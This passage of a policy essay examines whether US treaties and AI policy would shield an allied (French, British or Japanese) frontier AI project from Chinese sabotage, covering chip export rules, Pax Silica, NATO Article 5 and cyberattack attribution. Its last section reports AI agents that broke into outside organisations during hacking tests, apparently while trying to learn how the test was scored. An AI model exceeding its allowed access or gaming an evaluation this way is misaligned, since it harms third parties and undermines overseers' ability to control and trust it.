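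Russian officials said so openly. When the Duma, the lower house of parliament, ratified the treaty that April, Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Rudenko told it that the treaty created neither a military alliance nor a duty of mutual military assistance. Russia had been willing to make such promises to other partners. The Moscow Times' *State Duma Ratifies Strategic Partnership Treaty With Iran* (2025) also noted that Russia's similar agreement with North Korea had a clause on sending troops, which the Iranian treaty appeared to lack. *A new Russian-Iranian treaty* (2025), from the Polish research institute OSW, draws the same contrast and treats the Iranian treaty mainly as a political message to the new Trump administration. An Iranian academic article, *Considerations and key points in the Iran-Russia Comprehensive Strategic Partnership Agreement*, makes a similar comparison with Russia's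 agreement with Belarus.

The treaty entered into force on 2 October 2025, according to Iran Watch's *Comprehensive Strategic Partnership Treaty Between Iran Russia Enters into Force* (2025), so it was binding during the 2026 attacks but not during those of June 2025. The timing made little practical difference because Russia could meet its obligation by doing nothing.

Of the five responses, Russia's and China's came closest to standing aside, though both countries protested loudly. Their conduct is poor evidence of how the United States would treat France, a treaty ally. It is better evidence that protests offer little protection, since Iran suffered a second round of attacks despite the objections of two nuclear powers.

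### State, regime and programme

A patron can protect an ally's territory, its weapons programme or its government, and a limited strike may leave the government untouched. An Indian raid on Kahuta, for example, would have violated Pakistan's territory and damaged its programme while leaving Zia in power.

Washington cared most about keeping Pakistan, and Zia's government, on its side. In September 1985 CIA analysts warned that ending American aid could lead to Zia's overthrow or resignation, and that if he survived he would do less for the Afghan resistance and more nuclear work. American support also gave Pakistan's nuclear programme some protection, because fighters with better missiles could defend the country against Soviet or Afghan aircraft and also shoot down Indian bombers on their way to Kahuta. American air defences in France would likewise protect a data centre whether or not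 Washington approved of it, although they would not stop malware.

According to the Chinese editorials, an attack could destroy buildings and kill people in North Korea without a Chinese military response, as long as the government in Pyongyang survived. American treaty promises, by contrast, generally cover an ally's territory whoever governs it. In April 2017 an influential Chinese newspaper also offered North Korea protection if it halted its nuclear programme, according to The Christian Science Monitor, which was close to the bargain Rumsfeld had put to South Korea in 1976. But a plan to defend only the regime could still have drawn China into a war over the programme, because in the first hours of an attack China might have been unable to tell a strike on nuclear sites from the start of an invasion.

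Russia's treaty with Iran covers aggression against the state and contains no separate promise about the government or the nuclear programme. Russia would have the same modest duty not to help the attacker after a raid on an enrichment plant as after a full invasion. Even a promise this limited from the United States could matter to France if Washington disliked its AI project. American intelligence agencies might know where the project's processors were and how its power supply could fail, and a promise to keep this from Beijing would make sabotage harder without committing the United States to fight.

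## American treatment of allied frontier AI since 2025

Since January 2025, Washington has made several decisions about how much advanced AI its allies can have and on what terms, but it has not yet had to decide what to do about an ally's superintelligence project. These decisions are more direct evidence of American attitudes than the nuclear cases, although none involved a Chinese threat to an ally.

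### The chip rule of 2025

A week before Joe Biden left office, his Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that sorted countries by how many advanced processors they could buy from American companies. France, Britain, Japan and fifteen other close partners could buy almost without limit. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most of the rest faced a cap of roughly 50,000 processors each through 2027, though individual companies could apply for more.

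The rule's country groups did not match American defence treaties. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members faced a cap on processors, and fourteen of those, including Poland and the Baltic states, were NATO allies that the United States had promised to defend. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule treated France, Britain and Japan favorably. A French company could have bought as many processors as it could afford. The rule restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most capable private models, but largely exempted companies based in the eighteen partner countries. It also required American cloud companies seeking general permission to build abroad to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The administration apparently wanted its closest allies to have plenty of American AI while most of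 the computing power stayed at home.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, Donald Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and eventually replace it. The department argued that the rule would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. It did not object that allies would get too many processors. France, Britain and Japan could still buy processors without a licence under older controls, which mainly targeted China, but they lost the only American rule that had listed them as privileged customers.

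### The order against Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the American government cut foreign nationals off from Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model and the best available at the time. Within days, the AI policy researcher Anton Leicht (2026) wrote in *The Moonshot* that the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice.

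Leicht describes the result as a shutdown of the whole model, while Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, describes a cut-off of European access. Both may be right, because American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even inside the United States, so a company that cannot check its users' nationality may have to switch a model off for everyone. Leicht wrote too early to cover how the order ended. Anthropic later released newer versions of Fable, including the one that led the rankings in November.

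Leicht thinks officials did not aim to harm the allies and did not seriously consider the harm. He cites no inside account, but his view is plausible because the order lacked the exemption for close allies that the 2025 rule had included. Because the order concerned an American company's model, it is weak evidence of how Washington would treat an allied project, and better evidence that American officials may give little consideration to allies when they are in a hurry.

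It also gave the allies a reason to want their own project, much as the American troop withdrawal of 1971 helped convince South Korea's Park Chung-hee that he needed a nuclear bomb.

#### The European reaction

At the end of June, Euronews published an opinion piece titled *America can switch off the world's AI. Europe must adapt* (2026). The order also drew attention to *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario that a group of AI experts had published the day before. Its main character is a European civil servant who cannot persuade her superiors to invest in AI, and by 2031 the EU is close to breaking up. According to Caudron, it became one of the year's most discussed papers within days, and the timing probably helped.

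The scenario's message is that Europe should spend heavily on computing power. Caudron, a Belgian technology writer, thinks Europe should instead leave the race for the most powerful model and concentrate on using AI well, because no superpower could use AI as a superweapon without bringing down the world order it depends on. That assumes a lot, since Washington cut off Fable 5 without a superweapon, and doing so did not bring down the world order.

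In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access*, Imane Bello (2026) noted that the most capable models are often unreleased and urged Canada and the EU to jointly demand information about them.

At the Paris technology summit in December, Emmanuel Macron said that Europeans had "no choice but to accelerate" and could win the race, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, treating Europe's protector as the same kind of problem as its rival.

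### Pax Silica

The Trump administration's main offer to its allies on AI is Pax Silica, a partnership that the State Department launched in December 2025. It covers semiconductors, critical minerals, energy and advanced manufacturing. The original *Pax Silica Declaration* affirms a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security.

By the summer of 2026 Pax Silica had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. Thirty-five economies signed a separate statement on AI opportunity in June. Bean defends the initiative but notes that critics usually call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

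Britain and Japan are members of Pax Silica. The list of members in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) includes the EU but not France. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, reports that France was among the loudest sceptics and described the scheme as an attempt to "colonize Europe". Tao writes for China's Global Times, which has an incentive to publicise quarrels among American allies, but the quotation comes from Euronews.

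Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state who designed Pax Silica, described its purpose at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. He said the United States had to produce the best technology, secure its supply chains and make sure that "American-led systems are the global default". A French system good enough to replace American ones would work against that aim, even if France remained a loyal ally, but a British system built on American processors and sold through American companies might not.

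#### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, at a meeting that Helberg convened, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

The text, which Tulsa Today reproduces, names two things to protect. "Sensitive technologies" are goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and could give hostile actors who acquired them a military advantage or economic leverage. "Critical infrastructure" means the physical and digital systems behind those supply chains, such as ports, communications networks and the energy systems they need. The signatories affirm that "the safeguarding of these sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is a shared endeavor" and that "the security of each participant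 is strengthened by the vigilance of all".

The signatories did not promise to respond if someone attacked, although the second phrase sounds a little like a defence treaty. They agreed to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on security and resilience. The signatories also stressed cooperation in enforcing each country's own rules against "undue access, influence, or control". This wording applies much more naturally to a Chinese company trying to buy a port or obtain restricted chips than to a missile strike or a fire at a substation.

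A British data centre could arguably count as critical infrastructure, since the definition mentions disruption and degradation. If one were sabotaged, the British prime minister could cite the declaration to the White House, but the president could respond just by calling a meeting of the working group without breaking any promise.

Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* calls the declaration a non-binding political understanding that provides no money, starts no factories and gives no signatory a share of production. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, contrasts it with NATO's mutual defence treaty. The declaration does not amount even to a warning, one of the five responses open to a patron, because the signatories did not name China or mention any consequences.

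#### A change of vocabulary

The declaration refers throughout to "super intelligence", which Trump defined in an executive order of 29 September as covering everything people already call artificial intelligence. The term does not mean AI that far exceeds humans. A footnote in the declaration explains that some participants use "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" to mean the same thing.

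Bello objects that if every AI system is already "super intelligence", the word can no longer be used to mark the point at which a system needs closer checks. The same problem affects threats of sabotage, because a rival that threatens to stop superintelligence has to tell others what it would attack, and the American definition covers even an ordinary phone chatbot in France.

#### Why EU governments hesitated

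EU countries disliked the term. Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that they also objected to vague definitions and feared for their freedom to regulate. Key4biz explains that if the definition of sensitive technology is broad and the detailed rules come later, European governments could end up enforcing restrictions that serve American priorities, with no guaranteed access to American technology in return.

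Neither the Commission nor any EU government signed on 15 November. The next day Key4biz, citing the newspaper La Repubblica, expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign within days. It did not list France. It is unclear whether the four signed. The Standard's editorial, from the week after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November, still mentions only ten signatories.

China's foreign ministry replied that AI was "a shared asset of humanity" and that countries should not form exclusive groups, according to Tseng, a reporter for The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. China has its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which started in July with 29 members and soon had 37, mostly from the Global South. Kazakhstan belongs to both this group and Pax Silica, and Australia agreed to an AI dialogue with China within days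 of signing in San Francisco. Few governments seem to regard Pax Silica as a commitment to side with the United States in a conflict.

#### New controls on data centres abroad

At almost the same time as the signing, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American processors in other countries' data centres. Data centre owners in allied countries would have to keep restricted customers out. The rule is based on the premise that Washington keeps a say over American processors after an ally has bought them. On the same premise, Washington could also try to decide what the owners may train on them.

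### Leicht's plan for an allied project

Leicht is one of the few people who have worked out in detail what an allied attempt to reach the frontier would need. He is sceptical of the idea and thinks allies should normally buy access to American AI and make themselves useful to American companies. He says readers can take his plan as a proposal or as proof that the idea is hopeless. He argues that after Fable 5, anyone who believes both that frontier AI is decisive and that Washington is unreliable has to accept something like his plan.

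#### What it would cost

Leicht estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years. The largest item is roughly 3 million processors in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, with data centres that would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. The processor count is about 750 times the 4,000 that Mistral used to train its largest model. Leicht says he is no expert on data centres and claims only that his figures are of the right order of magnitude.

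| Item | Leicht's estimate, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Processors and data centres | 275–300 |
| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying the useful parts of existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented and government computing power for the first phase | 25 |
| Energy and power grids | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

The items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. EFAI, the new European laboratory, starts with a little over €1 billion.

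No single country could pay for this, so Leicht proposes a coalition. The EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely members, and he doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would reliably join. Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand could cooperate from outside. Governments would pay most of the cost at first and own the company in return, as European governments once did with Airbus. Researchers would run it, and each member would appoint a senior official to deal with them.

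The project would have to hire most of its engineers from American laboratories, because they would bring the methods with them. Leicht calls this a somewhat legal form of industrial espionage and expects the opportunity to close as laboratories become more secretive. He thinks the project could have a rough model within months of opening its first data centres, and might deploy a frontier model about two years after the project's launch.

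#### How Washington could stop it

Leicht expects the American government to be hostile to a foreign project whose declared aim is to build a frontier model. The government had just restricted one such model, and he finds it hard to believe that it would freely sell the project chips. If the project began to succeed, American intelligence agencies would worry about dangerous capabilities spreading and press for a halt to sales.

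The simplest way for Washington to exert pressure would be to restrict chip sales. It already has the legal powers, the supply runs through one American company, and there are enough American buyers to take whatever chips the allies could not buy. Washington could also use trade or security cooperation as leverage. For most of the likely members, this would be alliance coercion of the kind that Donald Rumsfeld used on South Korea in 1976.

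Leicht also imagines the United States buying members off one at a time, perhaps by offering Britain large data centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls. He asks whether anyone could count on a refusal. To prevent this, he wants members to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance, in a form they cannot take back.

American companies could slow the project too. Leicht expects AI agents to do most of the work in a leading laboratory by 2027, so the project would have to rent foreign agents until it had built its own. Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones.

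All these measures are peaceful. Leicht does not suggest that the United States would sabotage an allied data centre, and it would have little need to while it could withhold the American processors the data centre was waiting for.

#### Why Washington might not bother at first

Leicht also gives reasons to expect American tolerance. Chips are not dangerous in themselves, so officials would see a risk in selling them to an allied project only if they believed the project would succeed, and many Americans would not believe that. Nvidia wants as many customers as it can get, and when Leicht was writing, the company had much more influence with the Trump administration than Anthropic did.

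Nvidia's support probably matters less now. Spying allegations involving the company's former chief executive caused a scandal in Washington in November, and the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls soon afterwards. Leicht had warned that the company's influence might fade, though not this soon.

The tolerance he describes would last only as long as the project looked unimportant. If the processors arrived evenly over the four years, the project would have received 1.5 million when it deployed its first frontier model, after about two years, with another 1.5 million still to come. American officials would then have a strong reason to stop deliveries and could still do so, but it would be too late to keep the project from having a frontier model.

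#### The threat to withhold lithography and memory

Leicht proposes responding to a chip embargo with what he calls a coercion shield. If Washington blocked processor sales, the coalition would stop supplying things the American AI industry needs. The most important are the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The coalition could also withhold raw materials and, if South Korea or Japan joined, memory chips.

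Leicht wants both Nvidia and the White House to feel threatened. Nvidia cannot make chips without these supplies, so it would have a strong reason to ask Washington to leave the project alone. The coalition would be asking only for normal sales to continue. Leicht thinks this could work if American leaders believed they were far ahead and would rather accept a European project they did not take seriously than risk their own supplies. But he calls it a very risky bet, because the allies would use almost all their leverage on one project.

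The threat is also weak because it would hurt the coalition faster than it would hurt the United States. According to IO+, ASML earns only 1% of its revenue in Europe, and its EUV machines go almost entirely to the United States and East Asia. The machines already installed there would keep printing chips for some time, while losing new processors would hurt the project immediately. Many of those machines also make the chips the project wants to buy. ASML's EUV light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate against the machines themselves.

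The United States already tries to control what ASML sells. Congress is adding the MATCH Act, which would further restrict the sale and servicing of some older ASML machines for Chinese customers, to the annual defence bill. France and the Netherlands strongly oppose the Act. ASML is also Mistral's largest shareholder, owning about 11%, so a serious dispute over a French AI project would very likely involve the company on both sides.

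Leicht does not discuss a Chinese attack. His coalition might need American protection from Beijing while threatening to cut off American chipmakers, and an American president might well ask why he should risk a war for it. Chinese and American intelligence would probably also notice the project's progress at about the same time, so both governments could become alarmed at once, and Beijing might hope that Washington would stop the project for it.

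### Talks between Washington and Beijing

If the American and Chinese governments were both alarmed, they might also talk to each other. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for AI safety and said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that they also agreed on a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the White House said would meet by November. Trump's definition of the term would cover any kind of AI, so the dialogue's name does not mean that the two sides had agreed to discuss systems that surpass humans.

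Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC the two had agreed that humans should be involved in every major military operation that uses AI. He said this would not affect the two countries' competition in AI, and that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

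The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. It promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi had urged Trump to work with him to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Trump told NBC that he and Xi Jinping both wanted at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions. The Romanian news site Realitatea reports the interview in *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. The article also describes the "Peace Declaration" that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin adopted in Shenzhen, which covered strategic stability, international security, oil supplies and reform of the United Nations, but not AI.

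None of these accounts mentions a project in France, Britain, Japan or any other country. This is only weak evidence that the subject did not come up. John F. Kennedy's 1963 instructions to sound out Moscow about China's nuclear sites were secret, and an American president who asked Beijing about a French laboratory would have at least as much reason to hide it. The meeting could also worry European governments because the leaders of three nuclear powers discussed the world's security without them, and because Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things".

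The rule the two governments did announce, on human control of military operations, would be of little use against an allied project. It limits how armies use AI, and a French company could obey it while training a model of any size. To act jointly against that company, Washington and Beijing would first need to agree on a training limit and have some way to check that others were complying. Their own companies would have to comply too, and Bessent had just said that the American ones needed to stay ahead.

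## Whether defence treaties cover sabotage and cyberattack

The mutual defence clauses in the treaties that link the United States to France, Britain and Japan apply only to an *armed attack*, a term that none of the treaties defines. If China damaged an allied project, governments would first have to decide whether the damage amounted to an armed attack.

### The wording of the clauses

Under Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty*, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each of the others must then help, but it chooses how, taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". Under Article 11, members carry out the treaty according to their own constitutions, and the US Constitution gives Congress a say over war.

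The United States insisted on the loose wording. European governments wanted it to promise to send forces automatically, but it refused, according to NATO's *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025), the alliance's own explanation of the clause. CEPA's *NATO’s Response to Aggression* points out that the Americans also wanted wording that would keep them from being dragged into a war by an aggressive European action or having to defend Europe's colonies.

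The duty to help under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty arises when a member has suffered an armed attack and requests or accepts help. The treaty sets no procedure for deciding whether these conditions are met. In practice the North Atlantic Council, where all 32 members decide by consensus, would meet at once and might declare that Article 5 applied. But NATO describes the duty as falling on each member individually, and members can act on their own as well as through the Council.

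The Council has invoked the clause once. On 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, it agreed that Article 5 would apply if the attacks had been directed from abroad. On 2 October, after hearing the results of the investigation, it confirmed that they had been. Two days later the allies agreed on eight measures, including sharing intelligence, opening their airspace and guarding American facilities. Seven NATO radar aircraft helped patrol American skies until May 2002. None of the eight measures obliged an ally to fight in Afghanistan, and nobody accused the allies of breaking the treaty.

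Article 6 limits where the promise applies. It covers the members' territory in Europe and North America, Turkey, and islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer. It also covers members' forces, ships and aircraft in that area and in the Mediterranean. French Guiana, Réunion, New Caledonia and Hawaii are outside the covered area.

Article V of the 1960 treaty between the United States and Japan is looser than NATO's clause in that it does not treat an attack on Japan as an attack on the United States itself. Each country recognises that an armed attack on either of them in "the territories under the administration of Japan" would endanger its own peace and safety, and declares that it would act to meet the danger. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Significance of the Japan-U.S. Security Arrangements* nevertheless describes an American "obligation to defend Japan", which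 is how Japanese governments have long presented the treaty to their voters and to China.

The Japanese clause covers American bases and all the land that Japan administers, including the Senkaku Islands, which China claims. *Legal Framework of Japan's Self-Defense with the United States* (2020) explains that a foreign attack on one of those bases could also be an attack on Japan, because all 78 American sites that existed in 2019 stood on Japanese territory.

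Under Article 42.7 of the European Union's founding treaty, if a member suffers "armed aggression on its territory", the others owe it aid "by all means in their power" (quoted in Al-Monitor, 2026). On paper this is stronger than NATO's Article 5, though each member still chooses the form of its aid. The clause does not bind the United States, or Britain since Britain left the EU.

Only France has invoked the EU's Article 42.7, after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015. According to the Bulgarian article *Не е само член 5 на НАТО*, it preferred the EU clause to NATO's because it wanted direct European support for its operations abroad without involving the whole alliance. France could make the same choice after an attack on its AI project if it wanted help without American officers and investigators in its laboratory.

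### How governments extended the clauses to cyberattack

In April 2007 Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn. For about three weeks afterwards, floods of junk traffic disabled the websites of its parliament, ministries, banks and newspapers. Estonian ministers blamed Russia but could not prove that the Russian government had organised the attack. The defence minister, Jaak Aaviksoo, said that NATO did not yet regard cyberattacks as clear military action, so Article 5 would not automatically apply. Allies sent specialists, and in 2008 Estonia and six other NATO members set up a cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

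NATO's leaders affirmed in their Wales summit declaration of September 2014 that cyber defence was part of collective defence, because a cyberattack could harm a modern society as much as a conventional attack. The North Atlantic Council would decide case by case when a cyberattack would lead to invoking Article 5. The leaders also left each member responsible for protecting its own networks, and repeated this in a 2016 pledge.

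The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *New NATO Cyber Defense Policy* criticised the allies for leaving the threshold unclear. A NATO spokesperson had already defended this to journalists in Wales, saying that ambiguity could itself deter attackers, according to IBTimes UK's *Nato Summit 2014*. It may well deter a cautious attacker, who cannot tell how much damage would bring a response. But the ally cannot tell either, and a French government planning a vulnerable project would want to know before building it.

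In June 2021, NATO's *Brussels Summit Communiqué* (2021) recognised that the impact of significant "cumulative" cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. Defense One (2021) considered the addition of "cumulative" the most important change in the text. An attacker could previously hope to stay safe by keeping each intrusion small, but the allies could now add the intrusions together, though they did not say over what period or how they would measure the total. They also repeated that hybrid warfare, which mixes methods such as sabotage, hacking and disinformation, could lead them to invoke Article 5, and that they need not answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack.

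Albania has come closer than any other NATO member to invoking Article 5 over a cyberattack. In July 2022 hackers working for Iran, who had been inside the network for more than a year, wiped and encrypted data on Albanian government systems, forcing the government to close its online services. Prime Minister Edi Rama said he had considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. Albania broke off relations with Iran and expelled its diplomats. American investigators helped trace the attack, NATO condemned it, and the United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. Within days hackers struck Albania's border control system.

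Neither victim formally asked for collective defence, so the Council never had to rule on either case. Albania is the better guide to what Washington might do now, because by 2022 the alliance had accepted that a cyberattack could trigger collective defence, and the United States was confident about who was responsible. Even so, Washington responded with sanctions. Albania's losses were serious but mostly temporary, and larger ones might have led to a stronger response.

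*The Ankara Summit Declaration*, which NATO's leaders issued on 8 July 2026, reaffirms Article 5 and mentions hybrid threats, but it leaves out the earlier wording on cyberattacks and does not return to what counts as an armed attack. This probably reflects the length of the text more than a change of policy. It has six clauses, whereas the 2024 declaration had nearly forty, as Dublin City University's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* notes. NATO's explanation of Article 5, last updated in November 2025, still includes significant cyber and hybrid attacks.

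The United States and Japan took a similar position. In the *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee* (2019), their foreign and defence ministers agreed that a cyberattack could, in certain circumstances, be an armed attack under Article V of the U.S.-Japan security treaty. They would decide case by case, after close consultation. They too stressed that each country was responsible for its own networks and critical infrastructure. The South China Morning Post gave plants and the bases of Japan's armed forces as possible targets, both of which are very different from a private AI company.

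The United States and Japan added attacks "to, from, or within space" in the Security Consultative Committee's *Joint Statement of the Security Consultative Committee (“2+2”)* (2023). When their officials discussed cyber threats again in Washington in the summer of 2026, they promised to share information about attacks on critical infrastructure and the growing role of AI. *The 11th Japan-U.S. Cyber Dialogue* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records no new commitment under Article V.

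EU governments spent much of 2026 working out how to use their own mutual defence clause, Article 42.7. In April they asked officials for a plan, and Cyprus's president, Nikos Christodoulides, gave France as an example of a country that might need help. In May ambassadors rehearsed three cases, including a hybrid attack below NATO's threshold, according to Euronews (2026). Philenews' *Η ΕΕ δοκίμασε το 42.7 μετά από φινλανδικό αίτημα για επίθεση* describes a later exercise in which Finland invoked the article after receiving aid under a separate EU clause on terrorism and disasters. The scenario allowed for a crisis that begins below the level of an armed attack and escalates into one.

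### Five incidents

Suppose China carried out its threat against the French consortium. In each incident below, France would decide whether to ask for help, and the Council could declare by consensus that Article 5 applied. The American president, subject to Congress, would decide what the United States did.

| Incident | Is it an armed attack? | What investigators would have to show |
|---|---|---|
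| A missile hits a data centre near Paris | Yes | Who launched the missile |
| A cyberattack destroys equipment | Probably, if the damage is heavy | That the failure was deliberate and a state was behind it |
| A cyberattack corrupts a training run | Probably not, unless the losses are enormous or the attacks continue | That someone altered the data or code, and for whom |
| Someone steals the model, or an employee sabotages it | Theft is not; sabotage could be if it is very destructive | That a foreign government directed the thief or employee |
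| An attack hits the project's servers outside the treaty area | Possibly, but NATO's clause would not apply | Who was responsible, mainly for the host country's purposes |

#### A missile strike

A missile strike on French soil is the kind of attack NATO's founders had in mind. China might argue that the project endangered the whole world, but Article 5 has no exception for an ally that provoked the attack. A president who thought France had been reckless would have to rely on his freedom to choose the response. He could send air defence units and share intelligence while refusing to fire at China.

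The United States and its allies could probably trace a long-range missile from its launch, but a drone that took off from a cargo ship or a lorry would be harder to trace. In 2003 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) found that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile that hit the tanker *Sea Isle City* in 1987, so a state can sometimes plausibly deny even a missile attack.

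#### A cyberattack that destroys equipment

Malware could ruin thousands of processors by making a cooling system fail. The ICJ judges an armed attack by its scale and effects, so it should not matter whether a bomb or code caused the damage. American lawyers apply a lower threshold, holding that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. At the prices in Leicht's plan for an allied project, a 44-megawatt site, the size of Mistral's near Paris, would cost roughly $2 billion to $2.6 billion, more than many military targets cost.

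Governments have been more cautious than this reasoning suggests. The Stuxnet malware destroyed about a thousand uranium centrifuges in Iran before its discovery in 2010, yet no government publicly treated it as an armed attack. The Wales declaration also refers to harm that threatens national and Euro-Atlantic "prosperity, security, and stability". The loss of one company's data centre might not seem to do that, especially to allies that would rather not confront China. Any ally could block a declaration by the Council, although the United States could still help France without one.

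#### A corrupted training run

An intruder who quietly altered the training data could waste months of work without damaging any machines. The National Interest's *Would NATO Go to War Over a Cyberattack?* identifies the underlying difficulty as whether a cyberattack must have physical consequences before allies have a duty to respond. NATO has never settled this, but the French defence ministry wrote in 2019 that considerable economic damage could be enough.

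The direct cost of one ruined run is unlikely to meet the French test. Mistral's two-month run on 4,000 processors used about 5.8 million processor hours, or some $17 million at an assumed $3 an hour. If France was close to superintelligence, the delay could matter far more to it than the money, but the allies' statements refer to harm to societies, not to the loss of a technological lead. A campaign that spoiled one run after another might qualify because of its cumulative effect.

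France would also have to show that somebody had caused the failure, since training runs go wrong for ordinary reasons. To do so, it might have to let allied investigators see its data and methods. Some would be American, and American companies are the consortium's main competitors.

#### Theft or insider sabotage

States have always spied on one another without treating it as an armed attack, so the theft of a finished model would not trigger any of the clauses, however valuable the model was. An employee who deleted files out of a grudge would not trigger them either. NATO excludes events with no international element, including purely domestic terrorism. If a foreign government had paid the employee to burn down the data centre, France could call the fire hybrid warfare, but it would need evidence of the payments or the orders.

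The French police and courts would deal with most such cases. NATO could send a team of advisers, and the San Francisco Declaration offers Britain and Japan cooperation against foreign access to technology. The Egmont Institute's *This Means War! Operationalising Art. 42.7 TEU* argues that governments should reserve the defence clauses for attacks so lethal or disruptive that they amount to war, because using them for lesser attacks would weaken their deterrent value. It also criticises the EU's procedure, under which France activated Article 42.7 in 2015 simply by invoking it. This lets a government declare a doubtful case of sabotage to be armed aggression before anyone else has examined it.

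The EU is looking for a way to respond to aggression that falls short of an armed attack. In September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen proposed an emergency protocol that would let any member call the others together after such an incident. At the time, Dutch investigators were looking into suspected sabotage at more than 35 places on the railways, according to Știrile ProTV's *Europa își pregătește propriul „Articol 4*. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said the protocol would set out which tools members could use against such aggression (Daily Sabah's *EU security protocol must complement NATO, not duplicate it*).

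#### Servers outside the treaty area

If the consortium trained its model in a data centre in the Persian Gulf, even a missile strike there would not be an attack on France under Article 6 of the North Atlantic Treaty, because the data centre would be outside the area the treaty covers. A Japanese project's servers in Singapore would fall outside Article V of the US-Japan security treaty for the same reason. The attack would be on the host country, and an American president might still respond because of what he had promised it. In 2025 President Trump declared in an executive order that the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory or critical infrastructure as a threat to American security. A French project might therefore be covered by a more specific American promise in Qatar than in France, although a later president could revoke the order.

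Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta belong to the EU but not to NATO. If EFAI, the new European laboratory, used computers in Ireland, an attack on them would fall under Article 42.7, but the United States would have no treaty duty to respond. French Guiana is in the opposite position to Norway. It is part of the EU, so Article 42.7 should cover a data centre there, but NATO's clause does not.

### Proving who did it

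In 2001 the Council confirmed that Article 5 applied only after investigators had reported, although al-Qaeda was the obvious suspect. After a cyberattack the wait could be much longer. Investigators look at the malware, the servers used and the intruders' past habits, but a careful attacker can copy someone else's tools or work through computers in a third country. The best evidence may come from spies or intercepted messages, which governments are reluctant to show even to their allies.

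NATO leaves each member to decide who was responsible for such attacks. Its leaders called attribution "a sovereign national prerogative" in 2021. Soon afterwards, Britain, Canada and the United States blamed China for the compromise of Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email system, while NATO only acknowledged their statements and called on all states, including China, to act responsibly. The EU might play a larger part, because a 2026 planning paper offers a member that invokes Article 42.7 help in establishing who was responsible, according to Parapolitika.

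The American assessment would matter most to France, because American agencies collect more intelligence than any ally can. They could release what they knew or describe the evidence as inconclusive. By choosing the second option, a president could avoid a crisis with China at this stage without refusing any request from France.

#### Attacks that no state ordered

The clauses do not anticipate intrusions by AI agents, which investigators encountered in 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when some of them broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July,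 but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations in badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026).

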